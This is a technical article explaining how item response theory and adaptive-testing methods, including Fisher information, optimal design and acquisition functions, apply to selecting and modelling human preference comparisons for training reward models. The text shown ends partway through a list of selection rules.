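# Adaptive testing and item response theory for eliciting human preferences for AI

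## How test models and preference models share the same mathematics

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for measuring people through their answers. Each model gives the probability of an answer based on an unobserved quantity in the respondent (the latent trait), such as ability in arithmetic, and the properties of the question (the item). Test makers have used these models for decades to build and score examinations. The models also underlie computerized adaptive testing (CAT), in which a program chooses each item based on the answers so far and stops according to a preset rule.

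Like test makers, AI developers use people's answers to measure something. They want a chatbot to give responses that people judge to be good, but much of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. So developers ask people to choose between two responses, many times over, and fit a statistical model to the choices. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same equation as the Rasch model, the simplest in IRT, but with variables that represent different things. Methods that testing experts developed for choosing questions, and for correcting for differences among the people who answer them, could therefore be useful for preference data, though their known problems carry over too.

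### From comparisons to a reward model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers that people have written. Training usually goes further because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, good examples are expensive to write and there is no single right response when it comes to tone or politeness. Judging an answer is easier than writing one. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on the subject, compares two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish, and a reader who could write neither poem can still say which is better.

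The next stage therefore uses comparisons. An annotator, a person paid or asked to judge AI outputs, reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. Some developers collect finer judgments, for instance on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces them to a chosen and a rejected response before training. Developers then build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing the layer that predicts words with one that outputs a single number, the score. They train the network until chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones.

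The last step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Every reward model has flaws, and training can drift towards responses that exploit them, so a penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

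Comparisons are easier to get than model answers, but they are not cheap. Lambert puts a typical contract with a data vendor at about $500,000 and says buyers throw away much of the first batches while their goals and methods are still changing. Each choice between two responses also provides at most one bit of information, however long the annotator spent reading, and less if the outcome was predictable or the annotator clicked at random. A developer who could choose comparisons well, or estimate how reliable each annotator is, would get more information from the same budget.

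### One equation, two kinds of contest

All the models here use the logistic function, which turns any number z into a probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probability is 27% at z = −1, 50% at z = 0, 73% at z = 1, and 88% at z = 2. Solving for z gives the log-odds of the outcome, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that it happens to the chance that it does not.

Georg Rasch published his model in 1960. It gives each person an ability θ and each item a difficulty b:

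P(correct answer) = σ(θ − b)

A person whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. In a questionnaire, "correct" becomes "agree", or whichever answer the researcher scores as positive. The two-parameter model lets items differ in a further respect, their discrimination a, which is how sharply the probability changes with the trait:

P(correct answer) = σ(a(θ − b))

With a = 1, this is the Rasch model again, and a person one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time. That rises to 88% with a = 2 and falls to 62% with a = 0.5. With a = 0, everyone has a 50% chance of success, whatever their ability.

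The Bradley–Terry model is older. Ernst Zermelo wrote it down in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each competitor has a score s:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B))

So if response A scores 1 above response B, an annotator prefers A with probability 73%. The model treats choices as noisy, so even someone who knew both scores exactly and always predicted A would be wrong 27% of the time. To fit a reward model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. With a gap of 1, a choice of A adds −ln 0.73, or 0.31, to the loss that training minimises, while a choice of B adds 1.31, so less probable choices have more influence on the scores.

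Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, set out two ways to get from Rasch to Bradley–Terry. The shorter one treats a test answer as a match between a person of strength θ and an item whose strength is its difficulty b. The person wins by answering correctly, and otherwise the item wins. If a second competitor replaces the item, that competitor's score replaces the difficulty, so θ − b becomes s(A) − s(B) and the equation is Bradley–Terry. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, likewise describes a test as drawing its two sides from separate pools of persons and items, and a comparison as drawing both sides from one pool.

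The longer way explains more about annotators. In 1978 Andrich, in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, worked it out for people agreeing or disagreeing with statements, and the algebra is the same for AI responses. Suppose an annotator approves or rejects each response separately, against a private standard t. By the Rasch model the annotator approves A with probability σ(s(A) − t) and B with probability σ(s(B) − t). If the annotator approves both or rejects both, there is no telling which is better, so keep only the cases with exactly one approval. Writing D for (1 + e^(s(A) − t))(1 + e^(s(B) − t)), and taking the two verdicts as independent:

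P(approves A only) = e^(s(A) − t) / D

P(approves B only) = e^(s(B) − t) / D

Divide the first by the sum of the two. D cancels, and then so does e^(−t), which leaves

e^(s(A)) / (e^(s(A)) + e^(s(B))) = σ(s(A) − s(B))

When an annotator approves only one of two responses, the annotator's standard t does not affect the probability that it is the higher-scoring one. Suppose A scores 1 and B scores 0. A lenient annotator with t = 0 approves A alone 36.6% of the time and B alone 13.4%. A strict one with t = 2 approves A alone 23.7% of the time and B alone 8.7%. The strict annotator approves exactly one response less often, but for both annotators, A is the one approved in 73% of those cases.

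Andrich connects this with a remark by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. Someone who looks at two handwriting samples in a generous mood will think a little better of both, so the mood doesn't affect which one looks better. That is a good argument for asking annotators to compare responses rather than grade them. But it covers only generosity that applies equally to both samples, so a bias toward one of them, or toward long responses over short ones, still affects the comparison.

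Cancellation also works in ordinary tests, and adaptive testing depends on it. Under the Rasch model, the ratio of two people's odds of success on an item is e^(θ₁ − θ₂), whatever the item's difficulty. If the model fits, people who answered different questions can therefore be placed on one scale, as can AI responses compared with different opponents. The number of correct answers on a given set of items contains all the information the answers provide about ability, just as the number of wins in a given set of comparisons does for the scores. In the two-parameter model, the total must instead weight each answer by the item's discrimination.

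### Three ways of assigning the roles

A test answer involves a person and an item, while a preference label involves an annotator and two responses. The Bradley–Terry equation includes only the responses, and leaving out the annotator is a substantive assumption. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the standard pipeline assumes that each person has a preference about the response, that the task captures it, and that pooling the labels of people who disagree recovers the true signal. To include the annotator, researchers must decide who or what has the trait, and they have done this in three ways.

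| What has the trait | Part played by the person answering | Typical form | What a "correct" answer would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI response: its quality | Rater, more or less severe | σ(quality − severity) | The rating that the response's real quality deserves |
| The annotator: reliability | Test taker | σ(reliability × score gap) | A choice of the response with the higher shared score |
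| The person: values | Subject of the measurement | σ(a(value − location)) | Nothing; the answer describes the person |

Measuring the response is most like grading essays. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies this approach to 15 raters who scored news summaries from one to seven on four criteria. Its model extends the Rasch model to several grades. The log-odds of a summary receiving a grade rather than the one below it equal the summary's quality minus the sum of the criterion's strictness, the rater's severity, and a threshold for that grade. The model assumes that each summary has a quality that raters can judge correctly or incorrectly, and it treats the effect of a rater's severity as error. An ordinary reward model also assumes that responses have such a quality, but it treats all annotators as interchangeable.

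Preference models can represent an annotator's reliability as a slope. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give annotator k a competence β between −1 and 1 and write the chance of preferring A to B as σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), where r is a reward that all annotators share. This is the two-parameter model with the score gap in place of θ − b, and with the discrimination belonging to the annotator instead of the item. An annotator with β = 1 follows the shared rewards, one with β = 0 picks at random, and one with β = −1 systematically picks the worse response. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a related model that uses the annotator's probability of reporting the label consistent with the shared scores. A "correct" label here is one that agrees with those scores, which come from the annotators' own labels and not from an expert key. If most annotators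 prefer flattery, the few who do not will therefore look unreliable.

A comparison between two responses can also be written as a test item that measures a person's values. Suppose responses differ in caution and general merit, and people differ only in how much they value caution. A person who puts weight θ on caution scores each response as θ times its caution plus its merit. Let A be 2 units more cautious than B and 1 unit worse in merit. A's score minus B's is then 2θ − 1, or 2(θ − 0.5), so the chance of choosing A is σ(2(θ − 0.5)). This is a two-parameter item with discrimination 2 and location 0.5. If the two responses were equally cautious, the discrimination would be zero, and the comparison would not help measure how much the person values caution.

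*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) works with values in this sense. Its data include answers from 5,652 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey, recast as choices between opposed statements, such as that religion is or is not important in one's life. It describes each person with 32 numbers instead of one θ, but choices between two statements still follow the Bradley–Terry rule, with scores that depend on the person.

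The religion question has no correct answer because there is no standard outside the respondent to judge the answer against. A careless click can misreport what the respondent values, but that doesn't make believers right and unbelievers wrong. So a researcher may score "important" as 1 or as 0, and the model fits equally well with its signs reversed, whereas in an arithmetic test the answer key determines which end of the scale is high.

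Labels alone can't always show whether an annotator is unreliable or has different values. Someone whose tastes are the exact reverse of the majority's chooses by the shared rewards with the sign flipped, which is the equation for β = −1, so a sincere dissenter and a saboteur produce the same data. How to handle this depends on why the developer is collecting the labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgment, annotators who supply evidence about facts or a community's views, and annotators who have authority to decide because they represent the public. If the task is to apply the designers' rules or check facts, agreement between annotators is a reasonable sign of quality. If the annotators represent a population or speak for themselves, Coyne argues, there is no reason to expect much agreement, and down-weighting dissenters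 would discard some of the information the developer wanted.

Researchers also use IRT to measure the abilities of AI systems rather than people's preferences. The AI system is the test taker, benchmark questions are the items, and each response is marked right or wrong against an answer key. Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) introduce such models in *Item Response Theory for Natural Language Processing*, and Stanford AIMS Lab illustrates them with 50 language models that each answered the same 100 questions. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) write that benchmark builders increasingly use IRT to estimate capabilities and rank systems, but warn that benchmark data are often unlike the human test data for which statisticians designed the standard methods. Public chatbot arenas also rank whole AI systems, but they use human preferences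 instead of an answer key.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

The Bradley–Terry equation uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, and comparisons determine the scores only up to a constant. Analysts choose the zero point by convention, often by making the scores average zero. In chess Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry scores in another unit, that point is near 1500. Differences between scores are therefore meaningful but ratios are not, so a player rated 1600 is not twice as strong as one rated 800.

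One can also shift a reward model's scores by a different constant for each prompt without changing the probability of any recorded choice, because annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt. If a poem scores 3 and a piece of tax advice scores 2, the comparisons alone don't show that the poem is the better response.

Adding annotator reliability, β, to the model leaves the scale of the rewards undetermined, as well as their zero point. Doubling every reward and halving every β leaves their product unchanged, so Shejole and colleagues centre the rewards and rescale them to a standard spread at each round of fitting. Reversing the sign of every reward and every β also leaves the product unchanged, so fixing the sign requires an outside assumption, such as that most annotators are trying to do the job.

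The constant is harmless as long as it is the same for every item on the scale, which requires the comparisons to link all the items. McGrane, in *Rasch analysis of comparative judgements*, states that the graph of paired comparisons must connect all the objects, or their relative positions cannot be determined. Suppose annotators prefer A to B in three comparisons out of four, and C to D in three out of four. The estimated gap within each pair is ln 3, about 1.1, but these comparisons don't show how A compares with C.

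Comparing B with C would link the two groups, but if B wins every time, the estimate still fails because a larger gap always makes an unbroken run of wins more probable, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Hamilton and colleagues adopt the exact condition that Lester Ford gave in 1957: however the objects are divided into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other. Rating schemes also need links, so Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish caution against letting one group of raters score material that no other rater sees, since the raters' severity is then confounded with the quality of the material.

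The data for reward models seem to fall far short of this standard. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast them with an arena in which 130 chatbots were compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons each. In reward modelling, a response is typically compared with only one other response, once, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons and the comparison graph consists of disconnected pairs.

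The text of the responses supplies the missing links. A reward model computes each response's score from features of the prompt and response, so a choice between two poems shifts the score of every text with similar features, including texts that no annotator has read. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features, and fitting it is logistic regression on the differences in features between chosen and rejected responses. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can recover reward differences in this way if the true reward varies smoothly enough with the features. The links depend on the features, so two responses that differ only in ways the features miss will get the same score, however many comparisons the developer collects.

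All of these models make two assumptions, and both can fail. Unidimensionality means that a single latent trait accounts for the answers, so one number per person or per response is enough. Local independence means that, given the trait and the item properties, one answer adds no information about another, so the probability of a set of answers is the product of their separate probabilities. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so we can measure how much a single answer contributes, a quantity called Fisher information.

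## What makes a question or comparison informative

An answer is informative about a trait if its probability depends on the trait. When a question is so easy that everyone gets it right, the tester learns nothing from a right answer. Fisher information measures how informative an answer is about the trait.

### How much one answer is worth

Take a Rasch item, write p for σ(θ − b), the probability of a correct answer, and let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The logarithm of the answer's probability is

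ln P(y) = y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Its slope in θ shows how hard the answer pushes the estimate up or down. Since p changes with θ at the rate p(1 − p), the slope works out as

y(1 − p) − (1 − y)p = y − p

A correct answer pushes the estimate up in proportion to 1 − p and a wrong one pushes it down in proportion to p, so surprising answers push hardest. Fisher information is the average of the squared slope. Correct answers come with probability p and wrong ones with probability 1 − p, so

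I(θ) = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If the item has discrimination a, the slope becomes a(y − p), and the information becomes a²p(1 − p).

| Gap between trait and difficulty | Information, a = 1 | Information, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.001 |

When discrimination a = 1, one question matched to a person's ability gives about as much information as fourteen questions that are 4 units too easy or too hard. Doubling the discrimination quadruples the peak information but also narrows the peak, and when difficulty and ability differ by 2 units, the more discriminating question gives less information. A tester with only a vague idea of someone's ability may therefore do better to start with less discriminating questions.

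The formula also applies to annotators, with the competence β in place of a. In an evenly matched comparison, an annotator with β = 0.5 supplies a quarter as much information about the score gap as one with β = 1. An annotator with β = −1 supplies as much as one with β = 1, provided the developer knows that the choices are reversed. How informative a comparison is therefore depends partly on who judges it, and Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose the comparison and the annotator together.

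Under local independence, the total information I is the sum of the information from each answer. The variance of the estimate is approximately 1/I, and no unbiased method of estimation can have a variance below 1/I. The standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error, is therefore approximately 1/√I.

### The adaptive testing loop

Alfred Binet's intelligence test was already adaptive in 1905, and the GRE and GMAT later made the method familiar. A modern adaptive test starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the trait before the person has answered anything. It then picks the unused item that is most informative at the current estimate of the trait, records the answer, updates the distribution by Bayes' rule, and either stops or picks another item. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* that this procedure assumes the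 trait stays constant throughout the test.

This short run uses a standard normal prior (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and a bank with one Rasch item at every tenth of a unit of difficulty. The estimate is the most probable value of θ.

| Step | Item difficulty | Answer | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.0 | correct | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.4 | correct | 0.74 | 0.83 |
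| 3 | 0.7 | wrong | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.5 | correct | 0.70 | 0.71 |

After the first answer, the estimate is 0.40, the value of θ at which the answer's upward push, 1 − σ(θ), equals the prior's pull towards zero, θ. The prior counts as 1 unit of information (one divided by its variance) and the answer adds 0.24, so the standard error is 1/√1.24 = 0.90. At step 4, the program has already used the nearest item, at 0.4, so it takes the one at 0.5.

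Four answers have cut the standard error by less than a third. Stopping at a standard error of 0.30 requires total information of 1/0.30², or about 11.1. The prior supplies 1, which leaves 10.1 for the answers. A perfectly matched item supplies 0.25 at a = 1, so the test needs 41 items. At a = 2, each item supplies 1, and 11 are enough. Halving the standard error to 0.15 would take 174 items at a = 1. Real tests need more than these minimums because the program has only an estimate of θ and can't match items to it perfectly.

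Testers often state the target precision as a reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. *Procedures to Develop a Computerized Adaptive Testing*, about a test of narcissism, gives reliability as 1 − SE² for a trait with a standard deviation of 1, where SE is the standard error. A standard error of 0.30 therefore corresponds to a reliability of 0.91.

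In practice, test length depends heavily on the item bank. *Development of a Computerized Adaptive Test for Separation Anxiety Disorder Among Adolescents* simulated tests from a bank of 68 items. The tests needed an average of 17 items to reach a standard error of 0.3, 11 to reach 0.4, and between 7 and 8 to reach 0.5. Scores from the 17-item version correlated 0.95 with scores from the full bank, though part of that correlation is automatic because both scores include the same 17 items. The items averaged roughly 0.6 units of information each, more than twice the maximum for a Rasch item with two possible answers.

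Other banks do worse. With the 22 items of a workplace bullying questionnaire, a target of 0.32 would have used up nearly the whole bank, so *Applying Computerized Adaptive Testing to the Negative Acts Questionnaire-Revised* used 0.44 instead and recommended writing more items at the easy end. At a target of 0.447, the median child taking *EuleApp©*, an early-literacy test, needed 21 items, but the mean was 36.5 because a minority of children would have gone through most or all of the 177. Its designers loosened the rule after 49 items and again after 60. For someone answering questions about their preferences, a cost-based rule may make more sense. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), a paper on robots that learn what their users want, assigns a cost to each question and stops when no remaining question is expected to be worth its cost.

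Fisher information is less useful early in a test because the program computes it only at the current estimate of θ. After one correct answer, the program uses an estimate of 0.40, although anything from −1 to 2 is still plausible. Zhuang and colleagues describe one remedy, which scores each item by how well it separates the current estimate from other values within 3/√t of it, where t is the number of answers so far. The range is 3 units either side after one answer and half a unit after 36. Another remedy is to draw several plausible values of θ from the current distribution and average the information over them, as Sharpnack, Hao and colleagues (2024) did for Duolingo's English test in *BanditCAT and AutoIRT*.

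### Comparisons with several unknowns

Responses differ in more than one way, and a reward model has to learn how much each difference matters. Let x be the list of A's features minus B's, and w the list of weights, so that A's score minus B's is w·x and p = σ(w·x). The slope of the log-probability is now (y − p)x, with one entry per feature, and its average square is a matrix:

I(w) = p(1 − p) x xᵀ

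With two features, each comparison's information matrix has diagonal entries p(1 − p)x₁² and p(1 − p)x₂² and off-diagonal entries p(1 − p)x₁x₂. Summing these matrices over all comparisons, adding the prior's matrix, and inverting the total gives the approximate variances and covariances of the weights.

Under the formula, information increases with the difference in features and the unpredictability of the outcome, but a bigger difference tends to make the outcome more predictable. Suppose two responses differ only in caution, by an amount x, and the true weight on caution is 1. At x = 0.5, the annotator picks the more cautious response 62% of the time and the information is 0.06. Information peaks at 0.44 around x = 2.4, where the annotator picks the more cautious response 92% of the time, and falls to 0.09 at x = 6. Looking for toss-ups is right for Rasch items but wrong here, because a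 comparison between two identical responses is a perfect toss-up and gives the developer no information.

The advice is right again if something else can offset the caution. In the earlier example, A was 2 units more cautious than B but 1 unit worse in general merit. If a developer can change the merit gap while keeping the caution gap at 2, they should change it until this person finds the choice as hard as possible.

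With several unknowns there is also the question of what it means for one information matrix to be larger than another. D-optimality uses the determinant. The plausible values of two weights form an ellipse around the current estimate, and the ellipse's area is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant, so a D-optimal choice shrinks the area as much as possible. (With more weights, it shrinks a volume.)

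Suppose we want to estimate a person's weights on caution and detail. Each weight has a prior worth 1 unit of information, and the current guess for both is zero, so either response in a comparison is equally likely to be preferred. Comparing responses that differ only in caution, by 2 units, adds 0.25 × 2² = 1 to the caution entry of the information matrix. The diagonal is now (2, 1) and the determinant is 2. Another comparison on caution would make the diagonal (3, 1), with determinant 3, while a similar one on detail would make it (2, 2), with determinant 4. Both add the same amount of information, but D-optimality favours detail because less is known about it. Starting from the prior, ten comparisons on caution give a determinant of 11, while five on each give 36.

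Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives a convenient formula for the gain from one more comparison:

gain in ln det = ln(1 + p(1 − p) xᵀΣx)

Here Σ is the current covariance matrix of the weights, and xᵀΣx is the variance of the predicted score gap between the two responses. The D-optimal next comparison is the one with the most uncertain score gap, after giving less weight to comparisons whose outcome is nearly certain. A-optimality minimises the average variance of the weights, and E-optimality reduces the variance in the direction where the weights are least certain. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* extends optimal design to questions in which people rank a list, and *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) uses the information matrix to bound the error of the estimated preferences.

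Two features are easy to handle, but a language model has thousands. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, a small open model. Each comparison adds information in only one direction of the feature space, so with fewer than 4,096 comparisons, the developer always has only the prior to rely on in some directions. The features also change if the developer retrains the whole network. Liu and colleagues note that these design methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how good those approximations are.

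### Four goals that lead to different questions

The best question depends on the developer's goal. So far the goal has been to estimate parameters, but a developer may care more about predicting what people will choose or finding one very good response.

Suppose a developer can ask the user of a cooking assistant one more question. The user picks at random between near-identical responses and otherwise follows their tastes without error. Their tastes in poetry, length and spice are unrelated. The developer thinks there is a 45% chance that the user prefers rhymed poems to free verse, a 30% chance that they prefer brief recipes to detailed ones, and a 20% chance that they like spice. The current favourite soup recipe scores 6, and a spicy alternative would score 10 if the user likes spice and 2 if not. Of the user's future choices, 90% will depend on length, 10% will depend on spice, and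 none will involve poems.

| Comparison | Entropy of the answer (bits) | Information about tastes (bits) | Information about a future choice (bits) | Expected gain in the soup recipe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two near-identical copies of the favourite | **1.00** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rhymed poem or free verse | 0.99 | **0.99** | 0 | 0 |
| Brief or detailed version of a mediocre recipe | 0.88 | 0.88 | **0.79** | 0 |
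| Favourite or spicy soup | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.07 | **0.80** |

The best row is different for each goal. Entropy measures how unpredictable the answer is, from 0 bits when the answer is certain to 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. It is the easiest of the four to compute, but it doesn't distinguish whether an answer is uncertain because the developer lacks knowledge or because the user can't decide.

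Expected information gain makes that distinction by subtracting the unpredictability that would remain if the developer knew the parameters:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | parameters)

H stands for entropy. Machine-learning researchers often call this score BALD, after the algorithm in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011). In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a robot is learning how fast a user wants it to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would halve the range if the user could tell the two apart, but they can't. Information gain favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the user is sure of. When the uncertainty about the parameters is already small, it gives nearly the same choices as D-optimality, because the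 entropy of a normal distribution depends on the determinant of its covariance matrix.

Information gain can mislead because it treats all parameters as worth knowing, including the user's taste in poems. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case in which the task is to learn a curve between 0 and 1, but the learner may take measurements anywhere on the line. If it takes more and more measurements, ever farther from that interval and from each other, the information about the whole curve grows without limit while the information about the part between 0 and 1 shrinks to nothing. In one of the paper's experiments, enlarging the pool of candidate questions made the predictions worse, because a larger pool contains more unusual questions, which score highly on information gain.

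Expected predictive information gain measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the answer to another question, drawn at random from those the model will face later. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to David MacKay in 1992. To use it, the developer must specify what the later questions will be like. For a chatbot, a sample of real prompts would do, without labels.

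Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, make a similar argument about rewards. Many settings of a reward function's parameters rank all behaviours in the same order, so a developer who only needs the ranking wastes questions by trying to tell those settings apart. Their method lets the developer define when two reward functions are similar enough, for instance when they predict the same choices. The developer can also learn a reward function in one domain and use it in another. This matters for AI because, as they note, most people find it easier to compare two paragraphs than two scientific articles. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly argues that a system that learns by watching an expert may ask about situations it has already learned to avoid if its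 goal is to find the exact rewards.

If the goal is to find the best response, most information about a person is irrelevant. The spicy soup is unlikely to win, but it is the only comparison in the table that could change which recipe the developer serves. *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) rates a comparison by the expected score of whichever option is better. That is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8 for the favourite against the spicy soup, and 6 for the two copies of the favourite. The paper proves that when only one question remains and answers contain no errors, the comparison with the highest rating is the best one to ask. This generalises a result for pairs in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022). With noisy answers, the rule can do worse than the best choice, but only by a limited amount that grows with the noise. In practice,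 it often compares the current favourite with something that might beat it.

The predictive goal seems the closest fit for training a reward model, since the model must score responses that nobody has judged. Stanford's *Action* describes a different situation, in which a system has to serve users while it learns about them, so it must act well despite its uncertainty. Most published experiments with reward models have used the simpler rules. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), for example, found that information gain did better than entropy.

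### Why tests don't simply ask the most informative question

A program that always picks the most informative item will produce a lopsided test. If the algebra items discriminate better than the geometry items, it will mostly test algebra. Test makers therefore balance the content. *Chained computerized adaptive testing for the Force Concept Inventory* (2024) uses a physics test that students take repeatedly during a course, and fixes the share of items for each concept in advance. The program first selects the concept that is due and then picks an item on that concept.

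The program will also select a few items far too often. In an examination this lets people pass the answers to others, and in the physics course students might remember last week's questions and answer without thinking. The Sympson–Hetter method limits exposure by giving each selected item only a certain probability of being used, which is lower for popular items. Another method, a-stratification, saves the items with high discrimination for late in the test, when the estimate is good enough to make use of them. Sharpnack and colleagues replace each item's discrimination with a random draw around its estimated value before they compute the information, so that different people get different items. In their trials with 3,290 vocabulary items, the most popular item accounted for between 0.56% and 0.74% of all uses, around twenty times the 0.03% that each item would have if all were used equally.

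For preference data, content balancing would mean fixing the shares of prompts by topic, language and task, then looking for informative comparisons within each group. Otherwise the developer could spend most of the budget on whatever the reward model is least certain about, which may be garbled prompts or a subject that users rarely raise. Exposure control would mean capping how often one prompt, response or source model appears. Leaks matter less here because there is no answer key to pass on, although annotators may repeat an earlier verdict from memory instead of judging again. A better reason for a cap is that the peculiarities of one odd response will strongly influence the weights if it appears in hundreds of comparisons. The cap shouldn't be too strict, because the comparisons still have to link the responses.

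Both kinds of control reduce precision somewhat. The program skips the question it rates highest, so it needs more questions to reach the same standard error.

### The cost of calibration

The program computes an item's information from its difficulty and discrimination. Test makers estimate these in advance by giving the item to many people, a step called calibration. Sharpnack and colleagues say calibration usually takes hundreds of answers per item. At 200 each, their 3,290 vocabulary items would need 658,000 answers before the adaptive test could begin. This is worthwhile for a large examination because the same items then serve many thousands of test takers.

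Chatbots usually write a new response to each prompt, their style changes with each round of training, and a typical comparison in a reward-model dataset gets one label. Calibrating comparisons in the classical way would also be pointless if the aim is to measure the responses themselves, because after 200 answers about an evenly matched pair, the standard error of the score gap is already 1/√50, or 0.14, and more answers would add little.

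Test makers have a milder version of this problem whenever they add new items, which they handle by predicting an item's properties from its content. Sharpnack and colleagues train a model to predict whether a person of a given ability will answer an item correctly, using features such as a word's length and frequency, and numerical representations of text from a language model. They then find the IRT curve closest to those predictions for each item. The method can produce estimates for an item that nobody has answered, but these trials also used a limited number of answers.

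The adaptive test was more reliable than its length would predict. The older version used 72 vocabulary items per person, and scores from two sittings correlated at about 0.71. The adaptive version used 18 items and reached between 0.54 and 0.59, while the Spearman–Brown formula predicts only 0.38 for a test a quarter of the original length. We can't attribute all of the improvement to adaptive selection, because the new version also showed words one at a time instead of on cards of 18.

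A reward model can fill the same role for comparisons, since a developer can use its scores to estimate how informative a pair will be before any annotator sees it. But the selection formula treats predicted values as if they were known, a shortcoming that Sharpnack and colleagues acknowledge in their own algorithm. As a result, a program that selects for the highest information will tend to pick items whose discrimination the model has overestimated.

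A developer who wants to measure people instead of responses can stay closer to classical testing. The developer can give every user the same fifty comparisons and use the answers of a few hundred early users to calibrate the comparisons for later users, as long as the comparisons work the same way for both groups.

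## Choosing comparisons to train a reward model

Reward models have far too many parameters for the formulas in the last section. A model with 7 billion parameters would have an information matrix with 7 billion rows and columns, which no computer could store. Researchers instead calculate the information for a much simpler model.

### The last layer as a linear model

A reward model's earlier layers turn the prompt and response into a list of features. Its last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. If we treat the features as fixed, only the last layer's weights are unknown, and the score is linear in them. So x is the difference between A's features and B's, and a comparison contributes p(1 − p)xxᵀ, as before.

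In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) used this approximation to choose comparisons. They ran every prompt and response through an open language model to get numerical representations, then trained a small network to turn those into rewards. The network's last hidden layer has 64 units, so the information matrix is only 64 by 64, and a computer can invert it almost instantly.

In each round, their program draws 500 prompts with ten responses each. Each prompt yields 45 pairs, for a total of 22,500 possible comparisons, and the program keeps a random 20,000. It selects between 125 and 1,000 of these, obtains their labels, and retrains the whole network, including the layers that compute the features, on all the labels so far.

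The program can't find the D-optimal batch by trying every option, because there are more than 10^300 ways to choose 125 pairs out of 20,000. Shen's team therefore start from the information matrix M of all the candidates together and calculate how fast its determinant would fall if they gave a pair slightly less weight. Up to a factor that is the same for every pair, this is

p(1 − p) xᵀM⁻¹x

They then take the pairs with the highest values. A pair gets a high value if its outcome is uncertain and few other candidates differ in the same way. This shortcut is fast, but it scores each pair separately, so two nearly identical pairs get nearly the same value and can both end up in the batch.

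The last-layer approximation can also miss useful comparisons. If two responses have the same features, x is zero and the program will never select the pair, even if people would strongly prefer one of the responses. The network then won't learn to tell them apart unless labels on other pairs happen to change the features. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on informative features, and conjecture that it works well because the representations in modern language models are already close to linear features.

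*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* describes an alternative that covers every layer. The method trains the network briefly, records how the parameters move, and keeps the few directions in which they move most. It then tracks uncertainty along those directions with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The filter is updated after each answer. On simulated control tasks, the method needed no more comparisons than rival methods and ran much faster. The rivals included ensembles, which train several networks separately and look for pairs on which the networks disagree.

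### A trial of eight selection rules

Shen and colleagues compared eight rules. Two were D-optimal, and one of these also counted the information from earlier rounds. Among the others were:

- entropy, which selects the pairs with predictions closest to 50%
- maximum difference, which selects the pairs with the largest predicted score gaps
- a determinant rule that leaves out p(1 − p) and considers only how the features differ
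- a coreset method, which looks for a small subset that would train almost the same model as the full pool
- a batch version of BALD, the information-gain rule.

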